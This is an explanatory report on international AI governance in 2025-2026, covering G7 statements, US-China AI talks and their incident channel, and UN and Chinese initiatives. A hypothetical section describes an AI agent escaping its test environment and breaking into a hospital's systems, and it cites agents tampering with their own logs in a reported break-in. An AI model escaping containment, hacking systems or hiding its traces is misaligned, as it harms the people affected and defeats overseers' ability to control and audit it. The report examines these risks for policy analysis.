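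The Montréal declaration treats risk mainly as a question of trust. The ministers wanted people to have more confidence in AI systems, and they praised the reporting framework for making developers more accountable. They did not mention AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of control. This omission fit a wider trend, as the Paris AI summit had left out the same dangers ten months earlier.

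The G7's finance track also continued its work on security. Its cyber expert group, which brings together specialists from finance ministries, central banks and other financial authorities, issued a statement on AI that the British finance ministry published in October 2025 (HM Treasury, 2025). The statement encouraged governments to monitor the technology and address the cybersecurity risks it might create.

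Under France's presidency, the G7's digital ministers returned security to the top of their agenda. Meeting in Paris on 29 May 2026, they made secure AI the first of their four priorities and AI adoption the second (G7, 2026). They recognised that malicious actors might use AI to carry out cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They promised a "pro-innovation approach" to these risks and commended the revised reporting framework.

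The most practical new step was an agreement to start discussing how to make different countries' risk assessments easier to compare. Suppose a French institute rates a model as dangerous because it can find weaknesses in banking software, while an American one rates it as safe. Unless the two used similar tests, officials cannot tell whether the institutes disagree about the model or measured different things. The ministers wanted the OECD and members of an international network of AI testing bodies to take part.

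The Paris declaration did not mention loss of control. Its closest reference was to risks from "design flaws", a term that could cover anything from a faulty chatbot to an autonomous agent that escapes its test environment.

### The suspended models and the Evian summit

Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the other G7 countries saw how quickly the US government could cut off their access to American AI. The Trump administration barred non-Americans, inside or outside the United States, from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the order cited an unspecified national security concern. Anthropic complied by suspending access for all customers, including Americans. It had released the models on 9 June and announced the suspension on 13 June, two days before G7 leaders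 met in Evian, France.

Through the order, the United States on its own took a frontier model away from customers around the world within days of its release. No declaration by the G7 or the AI summits had given anyone the power to do that. The order also took the models away from the other six G7 countries, all American allies. A hospital or bank in one of those countries that relied on a suspended model would have had to find a replacement at once.

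Chan reports that many people outside the United States took the episode as a warning about dependence. Zach Meyers, of the Brussels research group CERRE, said that a country could be "in an extremely vulnerable position" if it lost access to advanced models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way to the summit that the episode showed a need to "build out and diversify". Canada had already announced a plan that month to help like-minded countries develop an alternative to the big AI companies, and the European Commission had proposed measures to support European AI.

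The leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June. The wars in Iran and Ukraine took up much of the summit, and the leaders discussed AI on the last day, at a working lunch on its "safe, rapid and effective deployment". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were due to attend, along with the heads of six smaller companies, one from each of the other G7 members: Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said at the lunch that it was in both American and European interests for the EU to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make companies release them responsibly.

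The suspension also led the leaders to discuss a scheme for "trusted partners", according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. These countries or companies could use advanced American models that Washington kept from other foreigners to build stronger cyberdefences against rivals such as China. A British bank, for example, might use Mythos to find flaws in its own software before a criminal did. Cybersecurity experts feared that the same ability could help attackers, which is the argument for controlling access.

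The scheme would have solved the immediate problem for the other six governments but left them just as dependent on Washington, which would presumably decide whom to trust and could change its mind. The discussion at Evian produced no published terms. The leaders' statement on growth does not mention trusted partners, and neither does 春夏冬's detailed account of the ministers' statement in October. Washington may still have arranged access for particular governments or companies separately.

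What the leaders did agree on frontier AI takes up one paragraph of the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth*, which Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also supported. It makes two requests and adds a word of encouragement:

- The leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector, and to consider its effects on productivity and jobs. They should do so together with financial supervisors, global financial institutions and technology companies.
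- They ask the cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices in light of recent frontier models, "as appropriate".
- They encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk more with the relevant institutions in existing G7 groups.

The statement is milder than a Reuters report in the Straits Times suggested, which said the leaders would task officials with "assessing" how frontier models could affect financial stability. It contains no deadline, no request for anyone to report back and no new duty for AI companies. If a central bank finds that criminals are using a new model to attack payment systems, it can already warn the others through the cyber expert group, but the statement does not oblige it to do so.

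The leaders were more direct with the companies in a separate text on children. They urged AI developers and online platforms to detect and remove sexual deepfakes and to introduce parental controls and age checks, according to Expansión's *Países del G7 aumentan la presión sobre OpenAI, Anthropic y otras tecnológicas* (2026).

Before the summit, *G7 France* predicted that the leaders would focus on improving AI safety and establishing strong international governance. At the summit, the leaders mostly referred frontier AI to existing groups of officials. France had half a year left in its presidency to secure a firmer outcome.

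### The October statement on frontier models

By September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Canada was also pressing for a new body. Carney said a global "technology stability" organisation would make sense, modelled on the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 created after the 2008 financial crisis to watch for risks to the world's financial system. According to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026), Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, raised the idea with G7 counterparts on 22 September and said the new body would evaluate models before their release. The Financial Stability Board relies on its members to put its standards into practice, so a similar AI body could warn governments that a system was dangerous but would need them to keep it off the market.

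France wanted something smaller, a high-level group inside the G7. Its minister for AI and digital affairs, Anne Le Hénanff, pursued the idea at ministerial meetings in September and on 20 October. The second was held online with the OECD present and ended with a chair's statement on the security of frontier models.

The statement went further than the Paris declaration in describing the dangers. Using the Japanese government's provisional translation, 春夏冬 reports that the statement names cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to loss of control, as well as misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The ministers discussed steps developers could take at every stage of a model's development, including before its release. They also saw a need for G7 members to coordinate how they understand risks and incidents and share information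 about them.

The statement points to existing bodies for the practical work, including the international network of testing bodies, the main standards organisations, an OECD working party and the Hiroshima reporting framework. Developers and independent experts would cooperate voluntarily. 春夏冬 observes that relying on existing bodies suited Japan, because a new institution would have reopened the question of who designs and leads it, while the current approach keeps a Japanese initiative near the centre.

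A footnote lists four G7 channels through which governments could coordinate:

- The digital and technology working group.
- The cybersecurity working group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies.
- The cyber expert group, in the finance track.
- The Ise-Shima Cyber Group, in the foreign ministers' track.

The number of channels helps explain why France wanted a dedicated high-level group. If an AI agent broke into a bank's systems in Milan and no one knew who sent it, the financial authorities would look after the bank, the cybersecurity agency would trace the intrusion, the digital ministry would contact the model's developer, and the foreign ministry would ask whether another state was responsible. Each would have a different G7 group to consult. A dedicated group could bring the four together, especially in a serious, fast-moving incident. The statement lists such a group as an option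 members could consider, but does not say they agreed to create it.

News reports gave the meeting more weight than that. Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety* says that the G7 had "agreed to strengthen cooperation" and would consider common methods of assessing AI risks, and that the ministers discussed rapid reporting of cyberattacks involving advanced AI. The ministers may have said all of this, but a chair's statement commits only the chair, and two weeks later it became clear that one member disagreed with the plan.

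### The American refusal and the 2027 presidency

Le Hénanff told the French Senate in early November that her efforts had failed. The United States was not ready to join the other six countries in a statement, and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment. UA.News' *US rejects France’s G7 advanced AI safety initiative* (2026), citing Politico Europe, says an unnamed White House official called the French proposal vaguely defined and worried that it would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official referred instead to Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which he said brought government and industry together to speed up innovation and the safe release of models.

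The complaint has some basis, because the G7 already had four channels and the chair's statement gave little detail about what a fifth body would do beyond connecting them. But Le Hénanff told the senators that the group would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents, which is a fairly clear role. Washington may have objected to that role as much as to any vagueness, since most of the models tested would be American. Its request to wait still left room for a later agreement, and France planned to return to the talks in December.

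On 4 December, the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced a meeting on competition in the resources that AI developers depend on. The ministers in Paris had listed these resources as computing power, data, energy and talent.

France also pursued AI safety outside the G7. On 9 November, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and agreed to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). The call names the Hiroshima process and the Evian meeting among the efforts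 it builds on.

Only two of the seven G7 countries were on that first list, although it remained open to others. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the British and Japanese prime ministers, Andy Burnham and Sanae Takaichi, took part in the meeting, and that Takaichi stressed that countries could choose different ways of overseeing models. The United States was therefore not the only G7 member that had not signed France's text, though it alone blocked the high-level group. American companies did sign, which suggests that they were more willing than their government to discuss common evaluations.

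The United States will hold the G7 presidency in 2027, when it will choose the group's priorities and write the chair's statements. The ministers in Paris welcomed the coming presidency but said nothing about its programme. The United States' year as host of the G20 offers a hint of what it might prioritise. *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that innovation ministers meeting in North Carolina in September 2026 called on countries to avoid regulations that would hinder technological innovation, including in AI, but also said that companies should deploy the technology securely and reliably.

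An American presidency with those priorities could keep the Hiroshima questionnaire going, since it is voluntary and American companies already take part. The high-level group has worse prospects unless the American assessment changes minds in Washington. Britain will preside over the G20 in the same year, and Burnham intends to put AI near the top of its agenda, Libnanews reports. Governments that want closer coordination could try again at the G20, which includes China.

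## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI, to set up an incident channel, and to keep humans in control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. American officials say humans must also take part in other military decisions involving AI, but China's public account of the discussions is vaguer. None of these commitments is legally binding. By early December 2026 it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel and what would require either government to use it.

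### The first talks, 2023 and 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. The White House said the two leaders saw a need for government talks to address the risks of advanced AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said they had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI between the two governments, and did not limit it to risk. Under that broader description, China could raise American restrictions on its access to AI chips, which the United States did not consider negotiable.

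Officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Afterwards the Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry and that the UN should take the lead in governing AI. The two sides issued no joint statement and announced no date for a second meeting.

Biden and Xi discussed the subject again in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, at the summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 Pacific economies. They agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and this time both governments published the agreement in almost the same words.

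The Lima understanding covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the steps that lead up to it. An AI program could still sort satellite and radar data and tell an officer that missiles were on the way, and a president might then have only minutes to decide whether to believe it. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, so each has to trust the other to keep the promise. The promise also required little change, since neither government had said it wanted a machine to order a nuclear launch. But the limit is clear enough that a commander on either side would know if he was breaking it.

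### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Under Trump, the two countries discussed AI safety again at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed to start a new round of talks. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argue such talks give the United States valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials can presumably see this too, which gives them a reason to be guarded.

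The first session took place in the United States on the weekend before Xi's state visit in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired it, according to UDN. Both sides were pleased with the weekend's meetings, which also covered trade. Bessent called them "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Neither description indicates what the two teams said about AI.

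China's commerce ministry called the session the "first dialogue" on AI, although officials had met in Geneva two years earlier. It was the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators run the new talks, whereas security officials and diplomats ran the Geneva session. Bessent and He have the authority to get quick decisions from their presidents. But a trade dispute could now stop the AI talks too, and the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

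Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, and the White House published the results in a fact sheet late on Friday, 25 September. It had two main items on AI:

- A dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet again by November.
- A "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

The Straits Times reports that the Chinese foreign ministry described both in similar terms. The presidents also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

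The two accounts differ on what to call the technology. Trump prefers "super intelligence", or SI, to "artificial intelligence". The White House said the two governments had agreed to use his term, as The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) also reports. The Chinese ministry's text used "AI" throughout, and Xinhua still referred to an "inter-governmental dialogue on AI" three days later.

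The negotiators do not currently use the same name for the technology in public. For now this disagreement is mostly about prestige, because American officials use "SI" (superintelligence) for everything that other people call AI. It would matter more in a detailed agreement, which would need a definition. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human. If the channel covered only "SI incidents" and someone read the term that way, it would exclude an ordinary AI agent that broke into a bank.

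The September texts give much less detail about how the channel would work. Berkowitz says they do not specify which incidents would be serious enough to warrant a warning, or what each side would have to tell the other. The public statements also leave out who would staff the line and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models, but none of the terms he mentioned would require a government to send one.

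### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent raised expectations for Trump and Xi's next summit, planned for the APEC meeting in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November. In a speech on 10 November, he said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two countries to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. That would have gone further than an incident channel, since testing is meant to find a dangerous model before it causes an incident.

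The presidents met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI safety risks, and should ensure that AI always remains under human control. The White House had not yet published its own account when RMF24 reported on the meeting in *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

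The next day, Bessent gave CNBC the American version of the understanding on military AI. He described it in two ways that amount to different rules. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and that AI should not run major military operations by itself. A ship's defence system that fires at an incoming missile within seconds, without waiting for an officer, would break the first rule but probably not the second, because shooting down one missile is hardly a major operation.

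The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The Czech outlet also asks how much human involvement would be enough. A commander might approve a whole operation and leave the individual strikes to a machine, or might have to confirm every strike. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. If they did, a human would still sign each order, but the requirement for human control would have changed very little.

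The military understanding of 2026 is weaker than the nuclear one of 2024, although it covers many decisions rather than one. Both governments published the same wording in 2024. In 2026 one government described a rule in a television interview, and the other published a general principle that is consistent with the rule but does not confirm it.

The wider APEC meeting added little. Chen Xu, the Chinese diplomat who chaired the preparatory talks, said members had reached an "important consensus" on AI, according to CNA's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says*. *APEC Summit* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the leaders adopted a general text called the Shenzhen Outlook and three documents on trade, connectivity and innovation. Trump spoke against "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, while Xi and other Asian leaders argued for regulating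 it and sharing it fairly, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026).

On the same day, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, held their first three-way meeting. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised to discuss reducing nuclear risks. Sputnik's summary of the declaration does not mention AI, though the declaration would have been a natural place to bring Russia into the 2024 understanding on human control.

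### The November round and the Miami summit

The leaders' meeting was separate from the second round of the AI dialogue, which UDN reported officials would hold on 27 November. UDN also reported that the two teams had been settling the agenda and the list of participants. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, that the next dialogue was still due that month. Abiri thought it should cover what developers must do before they release a system.

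In early December it was still unclear whether the round had taken place, and only UDN had given the date. If officials did meet, they had not announced a definition of an incident or said who would answer the line.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for a fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports the plan but mentions no AI agenda. Trade will probably come first, because the truce expires a few weeks later. George Chen, a consultant quoted in the same article, expected the two sides to choose an easy subject such as farm trade, which could build trust for harder ones. As host, the United States has already steered the G20's innovation ministers towards a text opposing burdensome regulation, so any new step on AI safety is more likely to come from the two presidents than from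 the G20 as a whole.

### An AI agent in a hospital

Suppose an American developer is training an AI agent on cybersecurity exercises. The agent escapes its test environment, finds a flaw in a Nanjing hospital's software and locks the staff out of patient records.

The hospital would probably notice first. Its technicians would see connections from rented servers, perhaps in a third country, and might be unable to tell which company was responsible or that an AI agent was involved. The developer might find out days later, especially if the agent had tampered with its own logs, as agents did in the Hugging Face break-in. Meanwhile, Beijing might want to ask Washington whether the intruder was American. Bessent has described a line that each government would use to warn the other about its own country's models, but it is unclear from the public terms whether a government may also use it to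 ask a question, or how soon the other must answer.

Once the developer knows what has happened, it has to tell its own government. The September agreement is between states and places no obligations on companies, so this step depends on the domestic reporting rules that the technology consultant Paul Triolo described to VOA. Without the developer's report, the American official responsible for passing on the information has nothing to send.

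Whether this incident is serious enough for a warning depends on the test used. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country, in which case Washington should warn Beijing as soon as it learns of the break-in. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, for example if an AI system knocked a hospital offline by accident. On Chan's test, the warning might come only after doctors had lost their records. The two governments have not said publicly which test they would use or which official would decide.

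That official would have reasons to hesitate. Giving a warning would mean admitting that an American system did the damage, which could expose the developer to compensation claims. It would also reveal to a rival what the agent can do. Staying silent might look safer if the Chinese technicians had not worked out where the intruder came from.

To send a useful message, Washington would have to tell the hospital when the agent got in, which addresses it used, whether it was still running and how to shut it out. Washington might also have to describe the software flaw, which other hospitals in both countries would share and which Chinese hackers could then exploit. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information, but there is no public explanation of how they would do so.

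Chinese officials might then accept the explanation, demand the developer's logs, or conclude that an American intelligence agency was using an accident as cover. Melanie Sisson of Brookings separates accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks with AI, but the two could look identical from inside the hospital. No public rule in the arrangement requires Beijing to acknowledge the message, hold off retaliation while it investigates, or keep the contents private. Washington's response would be subject to the same gaps if the agent were Chinese and the hospital were in Ohio.

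### What earlier hotlines suggest

Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The original link, which Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis, used teleprinters. Written messages gave each side time to translate and think, and operators staffed the line around the clock and tested it constantly. When Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft then taking off were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war.

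Unlike Johnson, who knew where his aircraft were going and why, a government warning of a runaway AI agent may not know where the agent is going or why, so its first message could be wrong. An AI channel therefore needs a procedure for sending corrections as well as alerts, and technical staff who can explain both. Triolo suggests that such staff could work through existing AI safety institutes or new regulators.

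The United States has had more difficulty reaching China in a crisis. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan in 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two countries had ways to reach each other both times, but China did not want to talk until it had decided on a position, so more equipment would not have helped. An agreed duty to acknowledge a message within, say, an hour might help, because an official could then answer without appearing to concede anything.

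The two militaries have come closer to a working routine on maritime safety. They meet every year to discuss it, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November they reviewed how both sides had followed agreed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026). The AI channel has no equivalent rules, so officials would have no agreed standard for judging an incident.

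Progress is slow even between the militaries. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials spent two days discussing crisis communications in Washington in early November, and that the two sides are still working on a memorandum about preventing accidents. Disagreements within the American administration have delayed it. Rules for ships and aircraft are easier to write than rules for AI agents, because everyone can see which country a ship or aircraft belongs to.

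### A first step, or close to the limit?

A confidence-building measure is a limited arrangement that helps rivals interpret each other's behaviour without having to trust each other first. The channel could serve as one. For example, if Washington told Beijing that its agent had entered the Nanjing hospital at 2:10 and used three particular addresses, the hospital could check this against its own records. Beijing would be more likely to believe the next message if this one proved accurate, while Washington would soon lose credibility if it sent false information.

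Supporters of the talks deliberately set limited goals. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim is to start a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson did not expect a breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later cooperation. Triolo believes an incident channel could stay useful when relations are tense, which is when misunderstandings are most dangerous.

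Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, is more doubtful. At a panel discussion there, VOA reports, he said September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both are reluctant to make concessions. McGuire still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence, and he disagrees with its supporters mainly about what it could lead to.

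Bessent's remarks support McGuire's caution. UDN's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關* reports that he said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which hackers are said to be using in cyberattacks. An American official who already thinks of Chinese models as weapons would find it hard to believe Beijing if it said that one of them had broken into a hospital by mistake.

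Competition limits what the two governments will tell each other more than it stops them from talking. They reached the nuclear understanding in 2024, while the United States was restricting China's access to chips, because neither side gave up an advantage by making that promise. A warning about an intrusion at a hospital would also give away fairly little, since the victim already knows that something is wrong. Warnings about dangerous behaviour that a developer has seen only in its own laboratory would be much harder to obtain, because they would reveal a capability the other country could not otherwise discover. A warning channel would have the best chance of working if it first covered visible damage to civilian services, and Washington and Beijing could rehearse it with an invented case before they needed it.

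## What have the UN and China's proposed world AI body added?

The UN has given every government a say on AI and has set up two new bodies, a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue, but neither can make rules. China has started its own organisation in Shanghai, and 38 countries had signed its founding agreement by November 2026. The agreement needs three ratifications to take effect, and only China and Russia are known to have approved it.

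### What a seat for everyone is worth

Most countries have no part in the smaller forums. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries belonged to none of them. Only the G7 members belonged to all seven. A UN General Assembly text has a kind of legitimacy that a G7 code lacks, because Zambia's government had the same chance to argue over the wording as the United Kingdom's.

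The UN General Assembly can pass a resolution by majority vote, but its resolutions on subjects like AI are only recommendations. If a majority outvoted the United States on testing frontier models, American companies still wouldn't have to test anything. Sponsors who want their text to have some effect therefore try to win over the countries that have the technology, usually by softening the wording, which leaves it vague.

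### Two resolutions in 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI, proposed by the United States, on 21 March 2024, and a second, proposed by China, on 1 July. Both passed without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored the first and more than 140 the second, and the United States and China supported each other's resolutions. Both resolutions exclude military uses, and neither addresses the concerns about biological weapons and loss of control that governments had raised at Bletchley Park.

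The American resolution, 78/265, is about "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for sustainable development. It calls on governments to encourage safeguards such as testing before release, protection of personal data and labels on AI-generated content, and to stop using systems that cannot operate in line with international human rights law. The Chinese resolution, 78/311, is about capacity-building. It calls for international help with infrastructure, skills and research in developing countries, and for a bigger UN role in organising that help.

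If a country's police wanted facial recognition software, for example, the government should, under the American text, test the software for errors and give it up if it cannot be used lawfully. Under the Chinese text, other countries should help that government train engineers and obtain computers so that it could build or check such software itself. The two approaches are compatible, and each resolution covers some of the other's concerns, which helps explain why nobody demanded a vote.

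The Chinese resolution calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. China can cite this phrase against American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips. The United States accepted the wording but has kept its restrictions.

### The Global Digital Compact and the bodies it led to

On 22 September 2024 the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of political commitments on digital technology, as an annex to a wider text called the Pact for the Future. Russia tried at the last moment to add a paragraph saying that the UN must not intervene in countries' domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the change, and then adopted the whole package without a vote.

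Most of the Compact concerns internet access, online safety and data. In its section on AI, governments promised a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on how to govern the technology, but they took almost another year to settle how either would work. They also asked the UN Secretary-General for ideas on paying for capacity-building, which led to a proposal for a UN AI fund.

The Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The panel summarises evidence and the Dialogue discusses policy, and both cover only civilian AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons in separate UN talks. The Dialogue's stated purpose, quoted in Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is to discuss cooperation, "share best practices and lessons learned" and help close digital divides. The Assembly did not ask the Dialogue to negotiate anything.

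The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* shows that the resolution's topics include gaps in skills and computing power, open-source software, and the social, ethical, cultural and linguistic effects of AI. The organisers grouped the topics into four themes: opportunities, divides between countries, safety, and human rights with human oversight.

### The first Dialogue, Geneva, July 2026

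The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026, beside an annual conference called AI for Good, and was open to all 193 member states. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the co-chairs counted delegations from 163 countries, more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries. By either count, the session drew far more governments than any of the AI summits.

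Six months of consultations came first. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that only governments ranked capacity-building above safety in their written submissions, and that transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly across the submissions. Governments that chose this ranking can still care about safety, because a ministry needs people who can test a model before it can do much about the model's dangers.

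The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Secretary-General António Guterres went much further than either, calling for a global system to govern AI, a pledge on child safety, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. None of these became a commitment of the meeting.

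The meeting's outcome was a chair's statement. The two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, identified four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI holds great promise for development, if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
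- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

Hardly any government would disagree with any of these points, and a developer could not tell from them whether it may release a particular model. The second point is the most substantial because it distinguishes using a foreign chatbot from being able to shape or check one, which goes further than the usual promise of wider access.

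Opinions of the Geneva session varied. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, called the Dialogue a "rare opportunity" at a time when international cooperation is shrinking. At a private discussion two weeks after the session, which Tanner and colleagues summarised, more than one participant saw it as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what would follow. The second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet authorised a third.

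### Open disagreement in the autumn of 2026

The Security Council is the only UN body that could impose duties on every state. It can adopt binding decisions when it finds a threat to international peace, but five of its fifteen members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can each veto them.

Britain called the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the Chinese researcher Yi Zeng spoke there. The council met on AI again in December 2024, when the United States held its presidency, and in September 2025, when South Korea did. At the 2025 meeting Michael Kratsios, the White House official who later led the American delegation in New Delhi, rejected any attempt by international bodies to take central control of AI. Governments and experts stated their views at these meetings, but none of the meetings led to a resolution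 regulating AI.

In September 2026 the heads of two leading developers, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, spoke to the council about the risks of the systems they are building, the Associated Press reported that month. Their appearance did not bring the United States and China closer. The American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and handing responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews's *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). China called for limits and close cooperation on safety, and its ambassador, Fu Cong, said the opposing position would help certain major powers keep their technological lead through monopoly.

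Because the United States and China could each veto a resolution, the council could act only on something both wanted. They might both support a resolution asking states to warn one another of runaway AI agents, since they had just agreed to set up a channel for such warnings between themselves, but they clearly would not both support a worldwide limit on training large models.

The General Assembly also split in November, when its Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a Russian resolution on civilian AI by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-authored it. China, India, Brazil and Egypt voted in favour, according to Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). The full Assembly was due to consider the text in December.

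The resolution calls for wider access for developing countries and respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, as the 2024 texts already did. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said it also declares that a few companies and states should not monopolise AI. CNews reports that Western governments objected most to the parts on sharing technology, but its account of their motives comes from Chumakov, who accused them of stalling. Some may have been unwilling to back a text from Russia and North Korea. Fewer than half of the UN's members voted for the resolution, so it carries less political weight than the two that passed without a vote.

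### From a Chinese initiative to an organisation

China had set out its own programme before the UN adopted any of these texts. Xi Jinping presented the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley Park summit. The initiative says AI should stay under human control and governments should test and classify systems by risk. It also says all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers that hold others back. It supports creating an international AI institution within the UN framework.

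In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, published a thirteen-point action plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. Much of it is about computing infrastructure, open-source software, data and common standards. One point covers safety, including testing for risks and sharing information about threats, and another supports the Global Digital Compact. Li also used the conference to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization, or WAICO.

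Representatives of 29 states signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, with Guterres present. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, South Africa, Kenya, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. The Business Times' *Waico* notes that none of the 29 was a G7 or EU member. Several more countries, including Brunei, Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of the month, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro* reports that China's foreign ministry counted 38 founding members by November.

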